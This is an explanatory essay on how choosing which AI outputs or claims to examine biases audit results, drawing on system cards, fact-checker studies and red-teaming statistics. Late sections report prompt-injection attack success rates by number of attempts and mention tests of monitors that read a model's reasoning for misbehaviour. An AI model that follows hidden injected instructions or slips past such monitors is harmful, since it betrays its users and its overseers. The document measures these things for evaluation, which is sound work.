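# Choosing which AI outputs to audit, and how the choice biases evaluations

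## How choosing outputs changes what an audit finds

In an audit of an AI system, someone examines a small part of what the system has produced and draws a conclusion about the rest. The part is small of necessity, since a popular assistant writes more in a day than any staff could read. So somebody has to pick, and the failure rate that comes out of the audit depends on the pick as well as on the system. (Fact-checkers met the problem first: their verdicts cover only the claims they chose to check.)

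A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations at release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures for how often the model writes text that breaks the company's policy on harassment. One figure is 17.8% of responses, and the other is about 0.056%, or one conversation turn in roughly 1,800. The first is more than 300 times the second, although both are for the same model and the same category of failure.

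The two figures differ because OpenAI tested different kinds of conversations. The higher figure comes from what it calls challenging prompts, real conversations it had gathered because its existing models were handling them badly. For the lower figure, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. It warned readers that error rates on the challenging set are not those of ordinary traffic. If two auditors had each run one of the tests and honestly published the result without that warning, one would have reported that the assistant fails more than one time in six and the other that it fails one time in 1,800.

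### Outputs, populations and samples

An *output*, the unit an audit judges, is one response or one completed task from an AI system. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure. The *population* is all the outputs that the audit's conclusion is about, such as every reply an assistant gave to the public in March. The *failure rate*, also called prevalence, is the share of the population that breaks a stated standard.

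Auditors can rarely reach the whole population of outputs, so they draw from a *sampling frame*, the list or log available to them, which may omit a good deal. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method behind OpenAI's representative figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their frame included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, enterprise accounts, requests from outside software, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best describe the remaining conversations. Sampling from that frame cannot show whether the model fails more often when people upload documents.

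Auditors can pick outputs from a frame in two broad ways. In a *probability sample*, every output in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, because an auditor who knows them can correct for the differences by weighting. In *purposive selection*, the auditor picks outputs for a reason, such as suspicion, severity or news value, and each output's chance of selection is unknown.

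Purposive selection is often the right choice. If an auditor wants to know whether a model can ever be talked into explaining how to make a nerve agent, most of a random sample would be outputs about unrelated things like recipes and homework. But readers can mistake the share of failures among purposively selected outputs for the model's overall failure rate. The part of the gap between the two that comes from how the auditor picked outputs is called *selection bias*.

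### The selection ratio

A single number captures how lopsided a pick is. The *selection ratio*, R, is how many times likelier an auditor is to pick a failed output than a sound one. Suppose a frame holds N outputs, of which a share p are failures, and the auditor picks each sound output with probability s. Each failed output then has probability Rs. On average the auditor ends up with pN × Rs failed outputs and (1 − p)N × s sound ones. To get the failure rate among the picked outputs, divide the failed ones by the total. N and s both cancel, leaving

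**rate among picked outputs = pR / (pR + 1 − p)**

Suppose a system fails on 0.2% of its outputs, and an auditor is 50 times as likely to pick any given failure as any given sound output. Out of 100,000 outputs, 200 are failures and 99,800 are sound. If the auditor picks 1% of the sound outputs, or 998, they also pick 50% of the failures, or 100. Failures then make up about 9% of the 1,098 audited outputs, compared with 0.2% of all outputs.

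The same relation is simpler in odds (failures divided by non-failures), because selection multiplies the odds of failure by R. When R is 1, the selected outputs have the population's failure rate on average. When R is below 1, the audit underestimates that rate on average. If a system fails 5% of the time and the auditor is a tenth as likely to pick any given failure as any given non-failure, the audit finds a failure rate of about 0.5%. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a reviewer skips long answers because they take an hour to check and the mistakes are concentrated in those answers.

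Working backwards through the formula gives the ratio that would turn one published figure into another. Williams and colleagues compared the challenging-prompt results for GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, with the rates they measured in real use after its release. This comparison is more reliable than the one for GPT-5.5, because the lower figure there was a forecast. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

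| Category of failure | Challenging prompts | Real use, per 100,000 turns | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 420 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 65 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 155 |

(Strictly, OpenAI did not pick the challenging set out of GPT-5.4's own outputs, so R here summarises the gap and isn't a literal chance of selection.)

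R varies more than twentyfold between categories, so the categories rank differently in the two columns. Sexual content is the most common of these failures in real use but third on the challenging prompts, while violence falls from second place to last. Someone deciding what to fix first would set different priorities depending on which column they used.

It also means that no single divisor will correct every figure from a hard set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether the model's replies change for the worse when the user has a typically male or typically female name. OpenAI chose the 600-odd prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, and it divides the result by 10 before reporting it. This is better than leaving the figure alone, but the correction is only as accurate as the guess at R, and the ratios in the table were far from 10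 and from each other.

When two models face the same set of hard prompts, the bias only partly cancels, so comparisons between them can still mislead. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some failure had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts showed the correct direction of change in 7 of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the hard prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change.

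### Why examining more outputs does not help

The formula does not include the sample size. An auditor who picks 100 outputs with p = 0.2% and R = 50 should expect to report about 9%, give or take 6 percentage points. If the auditor picks 10,000 outputs the same way, the expected figure is still about 9%, but the margin shrinks to roughly half a point. The larger audit therefore looks far more trustworthy even though its estimate is just as wrong. The bias disappears only when the auditor has examined nearly every output in the frame.

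Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tried this on PRISM, a dataset of real conversations in which people graded every language model response for satisfaction, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected appeared at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if they had drawn at random. They repeated this 100 times. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time.

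A ratio of two is mild. When the sample covered 5% of the responses, the correlation between whether a response was sampled and its grade was 0.029, which most people would dismiss as negligible. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that larger datasets make us more confident in mistaken conclusions.

The auditor also can't detect the problem by examining the picked outputs more closely. A fair draw from a system that fails 9% of the time would give a batch with 9% failures, and so would a draw with R = 50 from a system that fails 0.2% of the time. The two batches can be identical, so the auditor has to know how the outputs were picked to tell them apart. This is why Kawano and colleagues base the rest of their work on a probability sample.

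### The three points at which selection enters

Selection can enter an audit when someone decides *which inputs to try*, *which outputs to examine*, and *which findings to publish*.

The choice of inputs matters most when the auditor writes or collects the prompts. WildChat, for example, is a public log of conversations from people who were offered free use of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, other researchers have built benchmarks by picking small sets of difficult prompts from WildChat, while OpenAI's own team drew a representative sample and had newer models write the last reply. These two approaches would produce very different failure rates for the same model, even though both draw on the same log.

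When a system is already in use, auditors choose which of its existing outputs to read. Kawano and colleagues observe that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. This selection can then shape the inputs of the next audit. For the factual-error test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the new model conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing a mistake. It warned that the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in real use.

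Outsiders are least able to see the selection that happens at publication, which can make a record look better or worse. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing an older safety test that its models passed almost perfectly, and would report a harder one instead. That is sensible, because a test every model passes no longer measures progress, but it removes successes from the published record. A decision described in the GPT-5.4 card has the opposite effect. Results were substantially worse than before on two groups of tests that measure how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's staff read through the failures, concluded that much of the decline came from faulty grading, and said they would drop both groups from future cards until they had better versions. They may well be right about the grading, but a reader who counts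 only the results in later cards will still be counting a selected set.

If each stage's ratio applies to whatever the previous stage let through, the ratios multiply. Suppose the chosen inputs raise the odds of failure fivefold, a reviewer is five times as likely to open a failed output as a successful one, and an editor is twice as likely to print a failed one. The combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, the same as in the worked example, even though no single stage is very lopsided.

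### Picking badly and judging badly

Everything so far has assumed that the judge is right about each output. Judges make mistakes too, and *judging error* is a separate fault from selection bias. Either can occur without the other. A perfect judge working through a pick with R = 50 will report 9% for a system that fails 0.2% of the time. Now give a different auditor a flawless random sample and a judge that catches every real failure but wrongly condemns 1% of sound outputs. That auditor will report about 1.2%, six times the truth, with no selection bias at all. (When failures are rare, a small rate of false alarms can easily outnumber them.)

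The GPT-5.5 card includes an error that came only from how outputs were judged. On the challenging prompts about hate, the share of failing responses rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. A random sample would not have prevented this error, which was found by re-reading the verdicts.

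People who dispute an audit in public tend to make both complaints at once. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results, for *The New York Times*. According to the Miami Herald, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found 85% of the results accurate in October and 91% the following February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson replied that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on a benchmark full of errors, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

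Human graders with a corrected answer key would settle the first half of that answer, which is about judging. Google also has a point in the second half, about selection, which better grading would not address. The questions came from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from tricky questions that at least one model had failed in a pre-screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. So even if all of Oumi's verdicts were correct, 9% is the error rate on questions of that sort. The rate on ordinary searches could well be lower, but the test doesn't show by how much.

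Sometimes the published figures are not enough to separate faults in selection from faults in judging. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), classed 6% of chatbots' answers to its general English-language questions about voting in the US elections as inaccurate and another 6% as outdated. The share rose to 29% when incomplete and unclear answers were included. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, another evaluator, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The two groups asked different questions, and "contains at least one factual error" is a different standard from "inaccurate". Selection and judging surely each explain some of the gap between 6% and 36%. To find out how much, each group would have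 to mark the other's answers. Any disagreement over the same answers would come from judging, and any gap that remained under a single judge would come from the choice of questions and chatbots.

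## What studies of fact-checkers show about selection

Fact-checking organisations research public claims and publish a verdict on each one. Several of them follow the same politicians, and occasionally two check the same sentence, so researchers can compare which claims each organisation picked and, separately, what it concluded.

### How fact-checkers pick claims

PolitiFact, which a Florida newspaper started in 2007, rates statements on a six-step scale from True down to Pants on Fire, its label for falsehoods that are also ridiculous. Its journalists read speeches, transcripts, press releases and social media, and take suggestions from readers. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists five questions the journalists consider when choosing what to check: whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant,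 whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true.

Of the selection criteria, whether a statement sounds wrong probably affects the mix of verdicts most. If the journalists are at all good at spotting falsehoods, they will be more likely to pick a false statement than a true one, so the selection ratio will be above 1 before any research begins. By contrast, selecting for importance and likely spread favours famous speakers and heated subjects, which may or may not be where falsehoods are most common.

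The British charity Full Fact uses a similar list. Its staff look for claims that matter to a current public debate, could harm people's lives or have reached a wide audience, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026). They also take claims that illustrate a common trick, and posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged as possible misinformation.

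Fact-checkers also select after the research, by dropping some investigations that prove inconclusive or turn up no misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the published record towards false claims and clear-cut cases, and they warn against generalising from a set of fact-checks to trends in information at large. In their figures, for example, claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's published checks between January 2025 and March 2026, and would have made up 8% a year earlier. AI fakes may well have become more common, but Full Fact's staff could also have grown more interested in them, or better at proving them.

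Some researchers want to make selection more systematic. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) reports interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers around the world. Judging potential harm was central to how they set priorities, but they typically did it ad hoc. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) offers a model for forecasting the harm a claim might do, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have used in trials since 2024. When Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied a harm model of this kind to 112 AI-related checks published by Full Fact, they found little or no potential for specific harm in 66 of them. A written rule would make selection easier to explain and repeat, but the selection would still be purposive.

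Fact-checking organisations that choose claims differently publish different mixes of verdicts. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles and found that about 11% of PolitiFact's ended in True or Mostly True, compared with 29% at Snopes, which began with no special focus on politicians and covers all sorts of rumours. According to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Snopes chooses claims mainly by how much they interest readers, while FactCheck.org typically stops working on a claim once it appears to be true.

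### What a party's scorecard can show

PolitiFact displays the totals of each politician's ratings. In 2009 its editor, Bill Adair, compared these totals to the statistics on the back of a baseball card and called them a kind of batting average. Unlike a batting average, which covers every official at-bat, the totals cover only the statements PolitiFact's journalists picked. Adair said that same month that they check a statement when they think the speaker is wrong.

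In February 2011, the political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted PolitiFact's ratings by party in *PolitiFact assigns “Pants on Fire” or “False” ratings*, a post on the University of Minnesota blog Smart Politics. He covered 511 statements from the previous 13 months. PolitiFact had rated almost as many statements by current and former Democratic officeholders (179) as by Republican ones (191). It rated 74 of the Republican statements (39%) and 22 of the Democratic ones (12%) False or worse.

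Republicans may have said more false things, or PolitiFact may have been readier to pick a Republican's false statements than a Democrat's. In odds, the Republican figure is about 4.5 times the Democratic one. If PolitiFact rated everyone fairly, as Ostermeier assumed for the sake of argument, that 4.5 is the real difference between the parties multiplied by any difference in how PolitiFact picked their statements, because selection multiplies the odds. The whole gap is real if PolitiFact picked from both parties in the same way. If the parties were equally truthful, its selection ratio must have been 4.5 times as high for Republicans. Both differences could also contribute, for example by a factor of slightly more than 2 each.

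Other parts of the count don't settle the question. Among more than 80 statements by ideological groups and commentators who had never held office, PolitiFact rated 29% of the conservative ones and 31% of the liberal ones False or worse. If PolitiFact were generally hostile to conservatives, that should have shown up here too, although the numbers are small. But Ostermeier found it odd that most of the bad ratings went to the party out of power, since Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for almost the whole period. To settle the question, he needed either a list of the statements PolitiFact had considered and passed over or a random sample of what each party's officeholders had said, and he had neither.

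Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, wrote that PolitiFact follows no formula for the number of checks, and that it tends to check more statements from a person or party that makes a series of inaccurate ones. This is sensible news judgement, but it makes the party look less accurate than it is, even when journalists pick fairly from each speaker's statements. For example, in a party of ten politicians who all speak equally often, nine might say something false 10% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time, which gives the party an overall rate of 15%. If journalists check the tenth politician ten times as often as each of the others, 36% of the party's checked statements will be false.

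Farnsworth and Lichter (2019), in *Partisan Targets of Media Fact-checking*, found a similar party gap in checks of President Obama and members of the 2013–2014 Congress. PolitiFact was more likely to find Republican statements deceptive. The legislators whom PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker checked repeatedly were disproportionately party leaders or likely presidential candidates, and tended to be further from the centre than their party's median member. A harsher score for one party could therefore reflect which of its members were checked most often.

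### Who gets checked

Studies that start from published checks leave out the politicians nobody checked. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by starting from a list of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and counting each member's PolitiFact checks per year. Members averaged 0.38 checks a year, and most received none. A fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders had more than all the members from 22 states combined.

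Greene and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of party, controlling for factors including leadership, news coverage, social media activity, time in office and the quality of the sources a member linked to. Being a Republican was associated with 0.03 more checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). Being a leader, a category that included recent presidential candidates, was associated with about two more. Members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more checks.

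So prominence predicts who gets checked, and the study detected no difference by party. The top of the interval, 0.16, is about 40% of the average member's yearly count, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. This is good evidence against the complaint that PolitiFact checks Republican members of Congress more often. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about scorecards, which was about how PolitiFact chose statements from each politician. That complaint arose even though Ostermeier had also found nearly equal numbers of checks for the two parties, and Greene and colleagues counted checks without examining the claims or the ratings.

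As a remedy, they propose that fact-checkers add checks of a random sample of members, drawn separately within each state and level of seniority, and publish the statements they evaluated along with their reasons for deciding whether each was checkable. The random sample would bring in politicians who get no attention now. Records of the rejected statements would let critics see whether the journalists had left one party's doubtful claims unchecked.

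### Whether fact-checkers who pick the same claim agree

Some critics object to fact-checkers' methods as well as their choice of claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions before the events happen. They attributed both habits to a naive belief that political facts are never open to interpretation.

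Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had made the selection error they complained of, because they drew examples from several outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently. She also offered evidence that established fact-checkers reach the same conclusions. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in advertisements from 2008 and 2012, each checked by at least two of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post*'s Fact Checker. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the year and which outlets were compared.

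Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement among fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, since they might agree because they share the same politics. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

Uscinski is right that shared bias could produce agreement between fact-checkers. A small test by Markowitz and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. The four researchers each investigated the same ten statements by Donald Trump without consulting any published fact-check. They were unanimous on eight and split three to one on the other two, and their verdicts matched the published ones, though the four may also share the journalists' politics. But even perfectly accurate verdicts would be little evidence about selection, because researchers can measure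 agreement only on claims that both organisations chose to check.

Later studies measured how often fact-checkers chose the same claims, as well as how often they agreed. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race, and reported that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Appendix C* to their study, list 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post*, with 77 matching claims. Those 77 pairs make up 154 of the 1,503 articles, or about a tenth. If each distinct claim counts once, the overlap is nearer 5%, and as a share of the *Post*'s own checks it is almost a quarter. Because the same data can give all three figures, "one in ten" is unclear unless the denominator is stated.

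Lim described the two outlets' agreement differently in the draft and the published article. In the 2017 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* reproduces, Lim wrote that there was "little agreement" in the ratings and gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 2018 abstract, Lim wrote that the fact-checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but that agreement was much lower for ratings such as Half True and Mostly False. The two accounts are compatible because a standard kappa treats Half True against Mostly False as a complete disagreement, just like True against False, so disagreements in the middle of the scale can lower it. Readers who saw only the draft could easily have concluded that the two outlets contradict each other about what is true.

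Markowitz and colleagues found a much larger overlap because one of their two sources, the *Post*, had tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made during his first term. Its database reached 30,573 entries. The researchers took 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and looked for each one in the database, matching on wording, topic and date. They couldn't find 116 of them (22.6%), even though the database was about 60 times as long as the PolitiFact list.

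When both fact-checkers covered a statement, they almost always agreed that it was false or misleading. They agreed less about how severe the problem was. Across the 109 statements with severity ratings from both, the correlation between the ratings was 0.45, and most differences were a single step.

That near-total agreement is partly a product of the design. The database contained only claims the *Post* had judged false or misleading, and the researchers had only those with at least two "Pinocchios" on its four-point scale. The study would therefore have counted a statement as missing even if the *Post* had checked it and found it true or only slightly shaded. Some of the 22.6% may reflect disagreement about truth rather than a difference in selection. Consistent with this, 35% of PolitiFact's Half True statements were missing, compared with about 20% of those it had rated worse. A search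 in the other direction found less sign of such disagreement, as only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True appeared in the *Post*'s database.

Other pairs of fact-checkers overlapped less but showed the same kind of agreement. Markowitz and colleagues took 100 random PolitiFact checks of Trump and found that Snopes had covered 8 of them and FactCheck.org 21, with no conflict over truth in any. They had only 11 PolitiFact statements from Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, of which the *Post* had checked 6. Lee and colleagues matched 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims, or 6.4%, to claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 and differed for 228. The researchers read the 228 and attributed nearly all of them to differences in rating scale, emphasis or timing, or to claims that were not quite the same, which left one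 real contradiction. A stricter reader might have counted more, since the two sites disagreed about truth on 26% of the matched claims before those adjustments.

*In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) compared seven news organisations' checks of the second Trump–Clinton debate. The organisations checked 81 claims in total, but only one organisation checked each of 57 of them. On the other 24, they nearly always agreed about what was true. So they had broadly similar standards but picked mostly different claims. This can't be explained by their hearing different politicians on different days, because they all covered the same debate.

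Selection could still inflate these agreement figures. A claim that two separate teams check is likely to be prominent and may be unusually blatant, and Lim found that fact-checkers agree most on blatant cases. If both teams had checked the claims that only one of them picked, they could well have agreed less often.

### What happens when users pick

All of these studies compare one set of professional choices with another. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines choices made by the public. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can reply to a post and ask the platform's AI assistant, Grok, whether it is true. Grok answers most of these requests, usually within about a minute, so users choose which posts get checked.

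The researchers identified such requests by phrases like "is this true" and took a 10% random sample from January and February 2026, which contained 47,899 requests. After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were replies, 29,294 posts remained. They used another AI model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of those to be true.

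To study professional fact-checkers, Wack and Warren used FACTors, a dataset of English-language checks published by 39 organisations between 1995 and 2025. Only 8% of the verdicts were True, or 11% with Mostly True included. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. True verdicts fell from 13% of output in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

The exception is Wisconsin Watch, an American newsroom that answers readers' questions with a direct yes or no. True verdicts made up 73.7% of its checks in the dataset. The table compares these shares with those for Snopes, PolitiFact and Community Notes, through which volunteers on X attach notes to posts.

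| Source of the verdicts | Who decides what gets a published verdict | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Watch | Readers ask and the newsroom answers | 73.7% |
| Grok | Users of X who doubt a post | 51.4% |
| Snopes | Staff, guided by reader interest | 29% |
| Community Notes, as written | Volunteers | 27.3% |
| PolitiFact | Staff | 11% |
| All 39 professional organisations | Mostly staff | 8% |
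| Community Notes, as displayed | Volunteers, then a rule in the software | 0% |

(The Snopes and PolitiFact figures count Mostly True as true. The figures for Community Notes refer to the posts users had asked Grok about, and count notes that call a post "not misleading".)

The gap between 51.4% and 8% is slightly overstated, because the first figure leaves out Grok's mixed verdicts while the second includes partly true claims in its denominator. Including the mixed verdicts lowers Grok's share of true verdicts to about 41%. For selection alone to explain the difference between 41% and 8%, fact-checkers would have to be about eight times as likely to pick a claim that is not fully true as one that is. This estimate is rough because they were not picking from this set of posts. The professional checks cover three decades and many sources, while the requests to Grok cover two months on one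 platform.

Users also select, by asking about posts they doubt or want to mock, so the 51.4% doesn't estimate how much of X is true. Claude classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or not real questions, and excluding those raised the share only to 53.2%. Counting requests instead of posts gave 46.9%, because false posts attracted more requests each.

Grok, which supplied these verdicts, is itself an AI system that makes mistakes. In a sample of 600 requests, excluding posts it couldn't resolve, a second AI search tool, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones. Wack and Warren note that these agreement rates overstate the models' accuracy if both err in the same direction. They also cite earlier work in which an older version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of 188 posts, though the professionals agreed with each other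 only 59.3% of the time. Errors this frequent could shift the 51.4% by many percentage points. But more than four-fifths of Grok's true verdicts would have to be wrong to bring it down to 8%, even if Grok never rated a true post false.

How widely a post spread doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. Grok judged 49% of the most-liked fifth of posts true and 55% of the least-liked fifth. The share judged true also stayed between 49% and 58% in every topic. The likelier causes are therefore the preference for claims that sound wrong and the habit of not publishing confirmations. Wack and Warren did not test this and say their comparison can't show which criteria are responsible. Wisconsin Watch is suggestive because it employs professional journalists but questions reach them differently, though it is one newsroom.

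### A rule that removes every true verdict

Community Notes is the clearest case in this literature of selection at the point of publication. A contributor writes a note and classifies the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note, and the software displays notes that score well enough. Wack and Warren read the published code in August 2026 and found that the two rules that can give a note the status needed for display apply only to notes calling a post misleading. X's documentation describes the same policy and says the company plans to let "not misleading" notes earn that status eventually. The company paused rating statuses for these notes in March 2022, after raters often said the posts didn't need a note, and later restored every status except the one that leads to display.

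Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post in the sample was not misleading. X displayed none of them, although raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). Someone who studied only the displayed notes would conclude that every post with a verdict was misleading. No weighting could correct this, because notes saying a post is not misleading have zero chance of being selected.

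Even among notes that X can display, selection happens twice. Contributors wrote a note calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true, a ratio of about 2.5. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Together, the two steps make a post Grok judged false about 4.5 times as likely to carry a displayed note as one it judged true, which suits a system meant to warn readers about falsehoods.

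### What carries over to AI audits

The strongest evidence shows that the mix of verdicts depends heavily on who picks the claims and what they decide to publish. Evidence that selection distorts individual verdicts is much weaker, since organisations that picked the same claim mostly differed over degree. Whether American fact-checkers select claims in a partisan way is still contested. Members of the two parties in Congress get similar numbers of checks but sharply different ratings, and none of these studies observed the statements that journalists passed over.

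Failure totals for rival AI models are ambiguous in the same way as PolitiFact's party totals, because a model with a bad reputation will attract people looking for its mistakes. Uscinski's objection also applies when two AI judges agree about which outputs failed, since models trained on similar data may share their errors.

A company that runs an AI assistant can usually log its outputs, and an auditor with access to the log can draw a random sample from it. This is a large advantage over fact-checkers, who cannot randomly sample all the factual claims made in public because nobody has a complete list of them. Greene and colleagues could count the politicians PolitiFact had ignored only because a complete list of members of Congress exists.

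The high agreement between fact-checkers is less likely to carry over to audits of AI outputs. PolitiFact's staff discard statements that nobody can verify before they rate anything, and Full Fact abandons some inconclusive investigations. An auditor who samples outputs at random can't discard the ones that are hard to judge without reintroducing selection bias. The sample will include answers that are vague, half right, or correct only if the user meant a particular thing. These resemble the statements on which Lim found fact-checkers disagreed most.

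## Decide what the audit must establish

Even when an auditor can sample a system's log at random, the right sample depends on the claim the audit has to support. The table lists four common kinds of claim.

| Claim | Selection that supports it | Selection that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | A deliberate search for the failure | A random sample, unless the failure is common |
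| The system fails this often | A probability sample of the stated population | Outputs picked for looking bad, or a set of hard prompts |
| System A fails less than system B | The same inputs, number of tries and standard for both, with inputs drawn from the use in question | Each system's own red-team results |
| Failures are rarer than a stated limit | A probability sample large enough for that limit | A small clean sample, or a clean search of unknown power |

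### The system can fail in this way

*Red-teaming* means searching for inputs that make a system fail. It is the best way to select outputs when the audit needs to show that a failure is possible, because one failure that the auditor can reproduce is enough to prove it. This holds however the red-teamer found the input, and however many others they tried first.

A random sample is a poor tool for finding rare harmful replies. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a poison in one reply out of every 100,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random replies has about a 1% chance of seeing such a reply, while a service that sends 10 million replies a day would send about 100 of them daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also found that many queries have a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer even though the model nearly always refuses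 them. One refusal therefore doesn't show that a query is safe, but a red-teamer can test the query further by asking it 500 times.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without counting them.

The main risk is a judging error, such as mistaking a useless recipe for a working one. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a procedure would report a reproduced failure only 1% of the time when the model is incapable of it, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. A clean random sample barely changes those odds, because a capable model that rarely fails would usually produce one too.

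### The system fails this often

Red-teamers commonly report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attempts that produced a failure. They choose inputs they expect to cause failures, and they usually benefit more from a striking failure than from a clean run, so the selection ratio is high and unknown. Readers easily mistake the attack success rate for a failure rate because it is a percentage that counts failures.

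The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks of this kind succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 0% across 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

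All of these figures may be correct, but none measures how often the model fails its users. To work that out, an auditor would also need to learn from real traffic how often users run into such attacks and how good the attackers are. If one session in 10,000 met a single attack, and 17.8% of those attacks worked, as in red-teaming, about one session in 56,000 would end in a failure.

An auditor can estimate the failure rate from a probability sample of real use and calculate the margin of error. If 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn outputs are failures, the estimate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. When failures are rare, a sample of that size is too small. At a true rate of 0.1%, it contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The auditor then needs a much larger sample, or one that draws more heavily on suspicious outputs and corrects for this by weighting.

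"This often" also needs a unit. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to harmful behaviour, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

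### System A fails less than system B

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two rates would be worth comparing if auditors measured both perfectly. *Measurement validity* means that each published figure is a sound estimate of the rate it represents. Together these conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but much published work fails one or the other.

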